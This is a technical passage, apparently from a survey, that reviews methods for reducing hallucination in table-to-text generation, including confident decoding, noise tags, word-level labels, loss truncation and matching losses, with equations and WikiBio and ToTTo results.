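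That difference can change the most probable output. In the invented example of 1,000 infoboxes without an occupation, 600 of the references include the word "politician". If the program keeps that word 60% of the time, the word appears in only about 360 of the 1,000 sampled texts. The best probability for the model to assign to the word falls from 0.6 to 0.36, so a decoder that picks the most probable option now leaves it out. The lower probability also reduces the word's confidence score, which makes the program skip it more often.

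The model has to learn the confidence score and the text at the same time, so Tian and colleagues needed one objective for both. They treat the sampled sequence $z$ as a hidden variable. For a table $T$ and reference $y$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y \mid T) = \frac{P(y \mid z, T)\,P(z \mid T)}{P(z \mid y, T)}$$

They set $P(y \mid z, T)$ to 1, on the grounds that each training table has only one reference. The denominator is the true probability of each choice of words, which is unknown, so they replace it with $Q(z \mid y, T)$, the product of the keep and skip probabilities above. Taking logarithms and averaging over samples from $Q$ leaves an error term, a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Dropping it gives an upper bound on the usual loss:

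$$-\log P(y \mid T) \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\log Q(z \mid y, T) - \log P(z \mid T)\big]$$

Training minimises the right-hand side, which it estimates from four samples per reference. The second term is the ordinary word loss on the words that remain. Minimising this term alone would lead the program to skip everything. The first term counters this because it is lower when the program varies its choices than when it always makes the same one. Extra loss terms train the base model and the full model's word probabilities on the same samples.

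This objective doesn't require the sampled words to form a grammatical sentence. Tian and colleagues were surprised that the model still learned to write fluently, though it sometimes stops where the missing fact should be. One output about Constant Vanden Stock, a former president of a Belgian football club, gives his dates and then ends with "was a".

### Using the score to generate text

When the model generates text, calibration adjusts the probability of each candidate word to

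$$\hat{P}(y_t) \propto C_t(y_t)^{\kappa}\,P(y_t)$$

The model learns $\kappa$ during training and settled on 0.035, where 0 would leave the probabilities unchanged. If one candidate has ten times the confidence of another, calibration raises its probability relative to the other by only about 8%, because $10^{0.035} \approx 1.08$.

A stronger measure is to delete every word with a confidence below 0.125 from the finished text. A later version of the method instead uses a null token, which lets the decoder leave a position empty. Results were mixed in examples from a version with a Transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder. Raising the null setting from 0.5 to 0.8 removed the invented middle name from "Walter Henry Smallwood", but it only shortened "an American politician" to "an American" in the description of Vanden Stock, whose infobox gives neither a nationality nor an occupation.

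At both settings, the model wrote that the footballer Rohan Robertson had played for Carlton. The infobox doesn't name a team, and the reference gives his team as North Melbourne. One of Lebret and colleagues' models also assigned Carlton to Parker-Rhodes, and the team seems to be a common guess for Australian footballers.

### Results on WikiBio

Crowd workers rated 1,000 outputs from each model. Coverage is the average number of table cells that a sentence expresses:

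| Model | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | Faithful | Coverage | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT encoder and decoder | 44.8 | 77.6 | 43.0 | 77.6% | 4.33 | 98.5% |
| Structure-aware model | 45.4 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 66.1% | 4.47 | 88.6% |
| Copying model | 41.1 | 77.6 | 42.1 | 80.3% | 4.24 | 93.1% |
| Confident copying model | 38.1 | 79.5 | 40.6 | 86.8% | 4.05 | 95.4% |
| The same, with low-confidence words deleted | 36.6 | 80.2 | 39.6 | 90.7% | 4.01 | 91.6% |

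Confident decoding reduced the copying model's share of unfaithful sentences from 19.7% to 13.2%, and deleting low-confidence words reduced it to 9.3%. Coverage fell by about 0.2 table cells per sentence. That may be acceptable on WikiBio, but on WebNLG any loss of coverage would mean more errors. A model with a BERT encoder and a recurrent decoder lost more coverage, reaching 85.2% faithfulness but a coverage of only 3.90.

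The faithfulness figures are somewhat inflated because raters used the reference as background knowledge and accepted anything that it or the table supported. A model that correctly guessed "Bonanno" for Frank Lino would have counted as faithful. *Controlled Hallucinations* reports a separate evaluation without this rule, in which raters judged 68% of the confident model's sentences fully faithful, compared with 51% for an ordinary model.

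The confident model's sentences were about two words shorter, which could have improved precision by itself. Tian and colleagues tested this by cutting the last two words from each of the copying model's outputs. PARENT precision hardly changed (77.7), so the gain doesn't come from length alone.

They also removed the components one at a time. Precision fell from 79.5 to 78.3 without the sampled sequences and to 78.8 without the base language model. Removing calibration made almost no difference, as expected from the small $\kappa$. The improvement therefore came mostly from what the model learned to skip rather than from adjusting its probabilities afterwards. Skipping also explains the lost coverage, because without the sampled sequences recall was 42.4, slightly above the ordinary copying model's.

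### What attention can show

The confidence score rests on the assumption that a word is supported if the decoder attends to the table while writing it. But attention only shows where the decoder took information from, and the decoder can make a wrong inference from the right record.

The infobox of the politician Robert I. Marshall gives the district as "3rd", but the ordinary copying model wrote "district 41". Tian and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble with values it couldn't copy directly. The attention score is the same for every candidate word at a given position, so it can't favour "3" over "41". In the later version of the confidence score, only the base language model distinguishes the two, and it has no access to the table. The earlier version also uses the full model's probability, but that probability had already favoured "41". The confident copying model avoided the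 error by leaving out the district, while the version with an LSTM decoder correctly wrote "district 3".

Similarly, if the ordinary model inferred "criminal defense attorney" from "FBI" in Lino's photo caption, its attention to the caption would raise the score of an unsupported claim.

A low attention score can also be misleading, because the decoder's own vector receives table information from the previous step. A word supported by the table can therefore have a low score if the decoder read the record earlier. Tian and colleagues stop the training signal from flowing back through this path, which should make the model rely on it less, but table information can still pass through it.

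In *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, Juraska and Walker (2021) fine-tuned two pretrained models, T5 and BART, on descriptions of video games and studied the decoder's attention to the input. When a model had just copied a word, the lowest layer attended strongly to that word in the input. Higher layers shifted to the value the model was about to express. For example, attention to the rating "poor" rose just before the model wrote "distasteful". At the end of a text, attention often fell on a value the text had left out.

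Juraska and Walker used attention patterns to estimate which values each of ten candidate texts expressed, and chose the text with the fewest errors. On E2E, this lowered the slot error rate of a small T5 model from 2.85% to 0.04%, almost as low as the rate achieved by a reranker with handwritten rules. Attention is therefore a good guide to whether a text mentions a record.

The method was much less reliable for yes/no attributes, because the decoder attended to the attribute's name and largely ignored its value. In one example, the input listed a Linux release for *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, but the model wrote that the game wasn't available on Linux, and the method found no error. Juraska and Walker also left content unrelated to the input outside the method's scope, since they saw no reason to expect attention to the input to play a predictable part in producing such content.

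### Later tests of the explanation

Machine translation researchers have tested more directly whether hallucinating models neglect their input. They use attribution methods, which estimate how much each input word and each earlier output word contributed to the next word. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that a model largely ignored the source sentence during hallucinations, but the researchers had triggered these artificially by inserting a placeholder for an unknown word into the translation.

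Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, studied errors that the model produced itself. They misspelled words in English sentences, changed capitals or inserted a word at the start, and collected 2,200 cases in which the Chinese translation became unrelated to the source. The source contributed slightly more to these translations than to normal ones, although the language-prior explanation predicts that it would contribute less. A better sign of hallucination was that the contributions of individual source words hardly changed from one output word to the next. A table-to-text model that kept drawing on "FBI" for a whole phrase would show the same pattern, and its attention score could be high throughout.

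Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, got a more favourable result with unaltered German sentences. They measured the source's average contribution to each translation and compared it with a simpler signal, the probability of the translation. AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random other translation, so 50% is chance:

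| Measure | AUC, translations wholly unrelated to the source | AUC, all hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the translation | 93.5% | 83.0% |
| Contribution of the source | 98.7% | 84.9% |

Source contribution detected translations with no connection to the source very well, but across all hallucinations it did hardly better than probability did. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole sentence hides shorter errors. Additions in table descriptions are usually short, such as one invented profession in an otherwise correct sentence, so the second column is probably more relevant. The two translation studies used different attribution methods and kinds of input, which may explain why they disagree about the severe cases.

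Results for large language models are also mixed. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared how much a model attends to a supplied text with how much it attends to its own output. A simple classifier using this ratio could detect unsupported content, and one trained on a 7-billion-parameter model also worked on a 13-billion-parameter model. Using the classifier to choose among continuations reduced hallucinations by 9.6% on a summarisation task. This is better evidence for the explanation than a correlation, because favouring text with a more faithful attention pattern changed the outcome, though not by much.

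Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the explanation in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*. They propose that hallucinations occur when a model generates substantive words, which convey information, as if they were linking words, which connect parts of a sentence. In systems that answer questions using retrieved documents, they found that hallucinated passages depended more on the model's earlier output and less on the documents. This resembles the drop in Tian and colleagues' attention score for invented words.

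*ReDeEP* (2024), which studies the same kind of system, concludes that the attention heads usually find the relevant information and that the main failure comes later, when the model loses that information while generating the text. If so, even a perfect measure of attention would miss many errors. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) found that attention during hallucination differs from model to model, so a threshold chosen for one model's attention may not suit another. The sign common to all the models it examined was that words shared too little information with one another.

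### Uncertainty and hallucination

The language prior should matter most when a model is uncertain about the next word. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) proposes that an uncertain model favors words that are likely regardless of the source.

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, tested the link between uncertainty and hallucination on ToTTo. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when one word has all the probability and highest when every word is equally likely:

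$$H_t = -\sum_{w} P(y_t = w)\,\log P(y_t = w)$$

They trained an LSTM model with attention, averaged the entropy over each output for the validation set, and had people judge outputs from the top, middle and bottom 5%:

| Average entropy | Faithful | Fluent | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.04–0.27) | 99.0% | 100% | 72.8 |
| Medium (0.83–0.89) | 78.9% | 87.3% | 31.5 |
| High (1.83–3.74) | 41.3% | 46.0% | 10.2 |

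The relationship is strong, but it doesn't show that uncertainty causes additions. More than half of the high-entropy outputs weren't fluent, so the model probably handled those tables badly in every respect.

*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) reports an average probability of 0.2 for hallucinated words in summaries, compared with 0.5–0.6 for other words. Tian and colleagues nevertheless found that some invented words have a probability above 0.5. Low probability is therefore a useful warning sign on average, but it misses unsupported words to which the model assigns a high probability.

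Xiao and Wang also divided uncertainty into two parts by training five models on the same data. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models, and reflects choices the data leave open. The epistemic part is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction minus the aleatoric part, and reflects disagreement between the models. If three models each give a probability of 0.98 to a different word, each has an entropy of only 0.11, but their average has an entropy of 1.10, so nearly all of the uncertainty is epistemic. In image captioning, epistemic uncertainty correlated more strongly with hallucination than aleatoric uncertainty did for all four models tested, although the correlations were modest (0.27 to 0.36).

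They then changed beam search to subtract a penalty, $\lambda$ times the epistemic uncertainty, from each candidate's log probability. People judged 100 ToTTo outputs for each setting:

| $\lambda$ | Faithful | Fluent | Covers less than the reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 92% | 34% | 40.1 |
| 10 | 84% | 83% | 41% | 33.6 |
| 20 | 80% | 73% | 52% | 27.4 |

The best setting raised faithfulness by five percentage points, which could easily be chance with samples of 100, and lowered fluency by nine. A larger penalty also removed correct facts. One output originally said that the sailor Thomas Barrows had scored 164 points at the 2008 Summer Olympics, but with $\lambda = 20$ it no longer mentioned the Olympics.

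Penalising disagreement also can't remove an addition that all the models have learned. In the example of the 1,000 infoboxes, five well-trained models would each give "politician" a probability of 0.6. The aleatoric uncertainty would be 0.67 and the epistemic uncertainty 0, so the penalty wouldn't lower the word's score. Xiao and Wang suggest that mismatches between tables and references increase epistemic uncertainty. That may be true of rare or inconsistent additions, but when many references contain the same unsupported claim, more training data would make the models agree on it more closely.

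## Marking the noise in training examples

Augmented plans list a reference's extra entities in the input. A simpler method adds only a rating of how much unsupported content the reference contains. The model trains on all examples, including noisy ones, and at generation time the user sets the rating to its cleanest value.

Katja Filippova proposed marking the noise in training examples in *Controlled Hallucinations*. The idea comes from systems that take a desired length or style as an extra input. A program can measure a text's length directly, but it has to estimate the noise.

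### Two noise scores

Filippova tried two scores, both between 0 and 1. The overlap score is the share of the reference's distinct words that don't appear in the table:

$$\text{hal}_{WO}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

where $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the sets of words in the table $x$ and the reference $y$.

The other score compares two models trained on the same references. $LM_x$ is an ordinary table-to-text model, and $LM$ is a language model with no access to the tables. If the table contains a birth month, $LM_x$ should predict it better, because $LM$ has to spread its probability over all twelve months. If the next word has no support in the table, $LM_x$ may do worse, because the table leads it to expect something else. The score is the share of words for which this happens:

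$$\text{hal}_{LM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_t \neq y_t \ \text{and}\ P_{LM}(y_t) > P_{LM_x}(y_t)\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the word that $LM_x$ considers most probable at position $t$, and $|y|$ is the number of words in the reference.

Suppose an infobox says that Paul Martin is a writer but gives no nationality, and the reference is "Paul Martin is a French writer". Three of the six words are in the infobox, so the overlap score is 0.5. After "is a", $LM_x$ might give "writer" a probability of 0.9 and "French" only 0.01, while $LM$ gives "French" 0.03. If "French" is the only word to which $LM$ gives a higher probability than $LM_x$ does, the second score is 1/6, or about 0.17. The overlap score also counts "is" and "a" as noise, but this matters less because only the ranking of the examples affects the next step.

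Filippova divided the training examples into five groups by score and put a tag for the group in front of each table. The model learns what each tag means the way it learns the meaning of a word. During generation, the program always uses the tag of the cleanest group.

These tags should help for the same reason as augmented plans. In the example of the 1,000 infoboxes without an occupation, perfect tags would separate the 600 references that add "politician" from the other 400. The best model would then always add the word with the noisy tag and never with the clean one. Real tags are less accurate, so some additions remain even with the clean tag.

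### What the tags achieved on WikiBio

People rated outputs for 200 test examples, with three ratings for each output. Coverage is again in table cells per sentence. For comparison, Filippova included Tian and colleagues' confident decoding:

| Model | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Coverage | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 51% | 67% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Tags from the language-model score | 66% | 80% | 4.5 | 96% |
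| Tags from the overlap score | 76% | 82% | 4.3 | 93% |
| Confident decoding | 68% | 92% | 4.1 | 95% |

The language-model tags raised faithfulness by 15 percentage points without reducing coverage. The overlap tags raised it by 25 points but reduced coverage by 0.2 cells per sentence. Confident decoding was about as faithful as the language-model tags but covered less of the table. Its lead in the second column depends on how strictly the reader judges faithfulness, because raters often chose "mostly faithful" for inferences such as calling someone French because they were born in Paris.

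Filippova prefers the language-model score because it allows for paraphrases and simple inferences. One reference describes Ozren Nedoklan as a Yugoslav footballer and manager. His infobox lists no occupation and doesn't contain the word "Yugoslav", so the overlap score is high. But the infobox does list his clubs and his years as a manager, and the language-model score is 0.

Yet the overlap tags produced more sentences that were fully faithful, possibly in part because some unsupported additions are common in the training data. In the example of the 1,000 infoboxes, $LM_x$ has also learned to predict "politician", so the language-model score never counts the word as noise, while the overlap score always does.

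Length may also play a part, since the overlap score could rate short references as cleaner. The overlap model's sentences averaged 17.8 tokens, compared with 18.7 for the language-model tags and 17.2 for confident decoding. The three systems rank in the same order on coverage as on length.

Filippova also trained the model on only the cleanest fifth of the data, chosen by overlap. PARENT recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7, and precision was hardly better than the ordinary model's (76.3 versus 75.9). Tagging examples by the same score instead gave a precision of 79.5 and a recall of 40.9, so the model must have learned something useful from the noisier examples. Selecting clean examples worked much better on WikiPerson, perhaps because the model used there, BART, was pretrained, unlike Filippova's.

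### Labels for single words

A single rating can't show which part of a reference is wrong, so Rebuffel and colleagues label each word. In their example, the reference describes Kian Emadi as a British track cyclist born on 29 July 1992. The infobox supports "track cyclist" but not the birth date or the nationality.

Their program starts with the words that carry most of the facts, namely nouns, names, adjectives and numbers. It compares each of these words $y_t$ with every record $r$ in the table:

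$$\text{align}(y_t, r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_t \text{ appears in } r \\ \left(\dfrac{co - m}{M - m}\right)^2 & \text{if it does not, and } co \ge m \\ 0 & \text{if } co < m \end{cases}$$

Here $co$ is the number of times the word and the record occur together in the dataset, $M$ is the highest such count for any word with that record, and $m$ is 5. For example, "cyclist" isn't in Emadi's infobox, but it probably occurs in many references whose tables list track cycling. If $M$ were 105 and $co$ were 95, the score would be $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If $co$ were 35, it would be 0.09.

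Each word keeps its highest score across all the records. The program then uses a grammatical parser to split the sentence into statements, and gives every word in a statement the average score of its important words. If "29", "July" and "1992" scored 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, their average would be 0.23. Any word with a score of 0.4 or less counts as unsupported, so the whole date does too. Without averaging, only "July" would count as supported.

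Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2018) had already tried to label words in *Bootstrapping Generators from Noisy Data*. They trained a network to score matching tables and sentences higher than mismatched ones, and used the similarity between individual words and records to align them. Their text generator then learned to predict each word's label as well as the next word. They hoped this would discourage phrases like "from 1914", which a model often writes after mentioning a marriage even if the table has no date.

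Rebuffel and colleagues compared both methods with human labels on 300 WikiBio references:

| Labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata | 46.9% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
| Rebuffel and colleagues | 87.5% | 80.6% | 59.8% |

The accuracy of 87.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because the figures imply that about 23% of the words were unsupported, so a program that flagged nothing would be right about 77% of the time. The new labels still miss about 40% of the unsupported words and can also flag supported ones. For example, one infobox gives a banker's responsibilities as Europe and emerging markets "ex-asia", and the program labelled "excluding Asia" in the reference as unsupported.

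### A decoder with three branches

The simplest way to use the labels is to delete the unsupported words from the references. This shortened the outputs and taught the model to write broken sentences. One output about the gymnast Polina Miller gives her birth date and ends with "is a".

Rebuffel and colleagues instead keep the full sentence and change which part of the decoder learns from each word. Their decoder has three recurrent networks, or branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. Each branch $f$ reads the previous word and the table information selected by attention, and produces its own vector $\mathbf{d}_t^f$. A weighted sum of the three vectors determines the next word:

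$$\mathbf{d}_t = \omega_t^{\text{content}}\,\mathbf{d}_t^{\text{content}} + \omega_t^{\text{hall}}\,\mathbf{d}_t^{\text{hall}} + \omega_t^{\text{fluency}}\,\mathbf{d}_t^{\text{fluency}}$$

During training, the weights depend on the word's label. In the reference "Giuseppe Mariani was an Italian art director", the table supports everything except "Italian":

| Words | Content | Hallucination | Fluency |
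|---|---|---|---|
| Giuseppe Mariani was an | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Italian | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| art director | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The content branch has a weight of 0 at "Italian", so the loss on that word doesn't train the branch to produce it. The branch still receives "Italian" as the previous word when it predicts "art", so it learns from a complete, grammatical sentence.

During generation, the user sets a fixed weight for each branch. The researchers chose 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency, because turning the hallucination branch off lowered PARENT recall from 46.4 to 45.0 and raised precision only from 79.0 to 80.4. The hallucination branch never learned to write whole sentences, and giving it more weight quickly made the text worse. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, precision fell to 53.9 and BLEU fell from 41.6 to 22.6.

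The fluency branch is a weak point because it trains on every word, so it can still learn that a nationality often follows "is an". One published output describes the historian Wayne R. Dynes as American, although his infobox gives only his name, birth date and occupations.

### Word labels on WikiBio and ToTTo

These are automatic results for WikiBio. The last column is the share of output words that the labelling program flagged as unsupported:

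| Model | BLEU | PARENT precision | PARENT recall | Flagged words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying model | 41.8 | 79.8 | 45.0 | 4.20% |
| Unsupported words deleted from references | 34.7 | 80.9 | 42.5 | 0.74% |
| Three branches | 41.6 | 79.0 | 46.4 | 1.43% |

The three-branch model reduced the share of flagged words by two thirds with almost no loss of BLEU. But the program that flagged these words also labelled the training data, which favours this model, and PARENT precision didn't improve. A different multi-branch model without word labels still had 7.98% of its words flagged, so the branches alone don't explain the reduction.

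In the human evaluation, 76.6% of the three-branch model's sentences were fully factual, with a coverage of 4.46 cells. Deleting the unsupported words gave a higher share of fully factual sentences, 86.1%, but a coverage of only 4.07 cells. Rebuffel and colleagues left the ordinary copying model out of this evaluation, so the results don't show how much the branches improved on that model.

They argue that word labels are better than tags because their model had much higher PARENT recall than the overlap tags (46.4 versus 40.5). But their ordinary model also had higher recall than Filippova's (45.0 versus 42.0), which accounts for about half of the gap. In separate human evaluations, almost the same share of sentences was rated faithful, 76% for the overlap tags and 76.6% for the three branches. This comparison is rough because the raters were different, but it gives no evidence that word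 labels made WikiBio outputs more faithful. Coverage may be slightly better with word labels (4.46 versus 4.3).

The case for word labels is stronger on a deliberately noisy version of ToTTo. Rebuffel and colleagues trained the models on the original sentences, before annotators had removed the unsupported phrases:

| Model | Fully factual | Fully fluent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying model | 20.6% | 26.5% | 2.82 |
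| Unsupported words deleted | 50.0% | 8.8% | 2.71 |
| Overlap tags | 32.4% | 38.2% | 2.73 |
| Three branches | 55.9% | 50.0% | 3.61 |

The three-branch model scored best on all three measures. The tagged model often copied table values without building a sentence around them, as in "Output voltage range 1.25 - 37 - 37". The researchers think it was trained on too few clean examples to learn what a clean sentence looks like.

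These percentages all fit a sample of only 34 texts per system. If that was the size, the three-branch model had 19 fully factual texts, the deletion model had 17 and the tagged model had 11. The three-branch model's lead over the deletion model could easily be chance. Noise in the references can't explain most of the errors, because raters judged 79.4% of the noisy references fully factual. Many outputs weren't fluent either, so the task seems to have been hard for other reasons.

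Word labels also take more work than tags, which need only one score per example and no change to the model. The three-branch method needs a parser, a threshold and a larger decoder that took twice as long to train. Rebuffel and colleagues warn that counting co-occurrences may fail on tables of numbers such as RotoWire's, where a number like 12 can occur with almost any statistic.

### Dropping examples with a high loss

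Loss truncation needs no separate noise score, because it uses the model's own loss to decide which examples to ignore. Kang and Hashimoto justify it with the total variation distance between the model's texts and human ones. This is 0 if even the best possible classifier can't tell the two apart, and 1 if it always can. Unlike the usual loss, it can't become infinite because of a few bad references. If $p_t$ is the distribution of references that remain after dropping a share $c$ of them, then

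$$\|\hat{p} - p_{\text{ref}}\|_{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, \hat{p}) + 2c + c^2$$

For example, suppose a model never produces the 10% of references that are invalid and otherwise matches human writing. Its total variation distance is 0.1, but its ordinary loss is infinite. Kang and Hashimoto calculate a truncated bound of $\sqrt{0.21}$, or about 0.46, which is loose but finite.

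The bound holds whichever examples the program drops. Dropping those with the highest loss makes the first term small, but the bound doesn't guarantee that they are the unfaithful ones. That is an empirical assumption, and it can't hold at the start of training, when the losses carry little information. Training starts on all the data partly for this reason, and partly because a reference with an invented fact can still teach the model to write fluently.

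Crowd workers rated how much of the information in each news headline was in the article. Loss truncation scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. However, the loss truncation system also generated many candidates and chose at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Kang and Hashimoto didn't test that selection rule with an ordinary model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from truncation.

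Their only table-to-text result is on E2E, where BLEU rose from 0.64 to 0.72, but they didn't count added or missing values. A reference that omits a value has fewer words to predict, which can lower its total loss, so truncation may keep many of the omissions that cause most errors on E2E.

### When a high loss indicates noise

A high loss is a good sign of noise when the unsupported fact is rare and the rest of the sentence is easy to predict. The band Silkworm in Michael Dahlquist's reference is probably an example. But common unsupported facts have a low loss, as the politician example showed, and faithful sentences with unusual wording can have a high one.

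Averaging also hides short errors. Suppose 4 words in a 20-word reference are unsupported and have a loss of 4 each, while the other 16 have a loss of 0.5 each. The average is 1.2. A faithful reference with slightly unusual wording might average 1.3, so truncation would drop the faithful reference first.

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, found this problem on XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries in which errors typically affect three or four words out of 20. After some ordinary training, they ignored either the 50% of summaries or the 50% of words with the highest loss. Ignoring words made the outputs more factual, but ignoring summaries didn't.

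One example is about the rugby player Jack Lam, whose first name isn't in the article. The program dropped the unsupported words "Jack", "Championship" and "until 2018". It also dropped "two" from an unsupported "two-year contract" but kept "year", because "year" is easy to predict after "two". A word's loss depends on the words before it, so the later words of an unsupported phrase can have low loss and be kept.

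In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan looked only at the loss on entities, since other words dominate the total. They measured it after one pass through the training data, and then compared ordinary truncation with a version that ranks examples by their entity loss:

| Dataset | Loss, unsupported entities | Loss, supported entities | Outputs with unsupported entities: no truncation | Ordinary truncation | Entity truncation |
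|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical) | 1.59 | 0.33 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% |
| ASSET (simplification) | 3.39 | 0.30 | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 1.84 | 1.45 | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| XSum (news) | 0.95 | 1.35 | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% |

Entity truncation helped on the two datasets where the losses differed widely but was slightly worse than ordinary truncation on the news datasets. On Cochrane, it also cut the ROUGE score from 37.6 to 21.8, so the summaries changed in other ways too.

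On XSum, unsupported entities were easier to predict than supported ones, possibly because the starting model had already trained on XSum. Goyal and colleagues found that models learn unsupported details later than supported ones, so the loss should be most useful for identifying noise before the model has learned it. Truncation that starts too late would miss this period.

*Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) uses a separate classifier, rather than the training loss, to flag unsupported words in machine translations. When the researchers trained a translation model partly on another model's outputs, the classifier flagged 10.0% of the trained model's words as unsupported. Dropping high-loss sentences from training reduced this to 8.3%, and ignoring the loss on flagged words reduced it to 6.4%, with slightly better BLEU. This comparison favours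 the second method, because the same classifier flagged the training words and scored the outputs. Deleting the flagged words from the training sentences worked less well, probably because it left ungrammatical text, as it did on WikiBio.

### Tracing errors back to their examples

Common additions are hard to find by their loss, but they should be easier to find by how the loss changes when someone corrects the model. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, start from a few faulty outputs and corrected versions of them. They train one copy of the model briefly on the corrections and another on the errors. Each training example then gets the score

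$$S(x', y') = \ell(x', y';\, \theta_{\text{corrected}}) - \ell(x', y';\, \theta_{\text{error}})$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ stands for the settings of each copy. A high score means that correcting the model makes the example harder to predict, which suggests that the example encouraged the error. A reference that adds "politician" could score high even if its original loss was low. A classifier trained on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples then finds similar cases in the rest of the data.

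On E2E, the tracing method used five corrected outputs to find training examples to remove, and retraining BART without them reduced its rate of semantic errors from 6.08 to 2.76. Removing every example that the handwritten rules of Dušek and colleagues would have changed reduced the rate to 1.43, but those rules took a manual analysis of hundreds of examples and work only for E2E. The tracing method still discards whole examples, including their faithful parts, and it can find only the kinds of error that someone has corrected.

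### Tags and word filters in large language models

Duong and colleagues report that existing methods against unfaithful text have mixed results with recent large language models, so gains on small networks may not carry over. The tag idea has had some success outside table-to-text generation. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 to answer questions from supplied documents. They produced unfaithful answers by switching off attention heads that copy information from the documents, rather than estimating the noise in existing answers. They marked faithful answers with one tag and unfaithful answers with another.

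The 7-billion-parameter model's average faithfulness score was 82.4 with the faithful tag, compared with 73.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. The system also used the unfaithful tag during decoding to lower the probability of words that an unfaithful answer would contain, so the tags in training account for only part of the gain. On one of the five datasets, the model included 42.1% of the reference answer's claims, down from 47.9%.

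Word-level filtering has also been used in fine-tuning large language models, but to select words that are useful for training. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, treat the words of fine-tuning examples as noisy labels and drop those with little influence on the task. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) scores words on measures that include their importance for reasoning, and also leaves low-scoring words out of the loss. A word such as "Silkworm" can be informative without being supported by the table, so a filter for table-to-text generation would also have to compare each word with the input.

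## Loss terms that match the text to the table

Noise tags, word labels and loss truncation all change how much a model learns from each reference, but the reference remains the only thing the model's text has to match. Wang and colleagues, who also introduced PARENT-T, added two terms to the training loss that bring in the table:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mle}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disagree}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}}$$

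The first term is the usual maximum-likelihood loss. The second compares the average vector of the table with that of the reference. The third uses optimal transport to measure how well the nouns in the model's text match the nouns in the table. The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight the two extra terms.

A matching term can make an unsupported claim more expensive. In the example of the 1,000 infoboxes without an occupation, likelihood training leads the model to add "politician" with a probability of 0.6. Suppose that adding the word also incurs a weighted matching penalty of $c$. The average loss becomes

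$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p) + c\,p$$

With $c = 0.4$, the loss is lowest at $p = 0.5$. With any larger penalty, omitting the word becomes more probable than including it, so a decoder that always picks the most probable option will omit it. But lowering $p$ to 0.1 would require a penalty of about 5.6, because most references still include the word. A matching loss can therefore make a common addition rarer, but the model will always give it some probability.

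### Comparing two averages

The simpler of the two terms is the squared distance between two average vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disagree}} = \|\bar{\mathbf{t}} - \bar{\mathbf{r}}\|^2$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{t}}$ is the average of the Transformer's vectors for the words in the table, and $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ is the average for the words in the reference. If the averages were (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.5), the loss would be 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Wang and colleagues adapted the idea from machine translation, where a sentence and its translation should mean nearly the same thing.

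A table and its reference often differ in content. For example, Michael Dahlquist's reference mentions the band Silkworm, which isn't in his infobox, and this mention contributes to $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$. Reducing the distance therefore pulls the table's vector towards a text with an unsupported fact. If many similar tables have references with the same kind of addition, the table's vector could come to encode that addition.

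This term also doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it can affect the output only indirectly, by changing the vectors that the decoder uses. Because it compares averages, it is insensitive to small errors. In an 80-word text, one wrong city directly changes only one of the 80 vectors.

### Moving mass between nouns

Optimal transport is the problem of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here the places are words. Each of the $n$ nouns in the table starts with a mass of $1/n$, and each of the $m$ nouns in the text has to receive a mass of $1/m$. Moving mass between two words costs more if their vectors $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ point in different directions, as measured by the cosine distance:

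$$d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}$$

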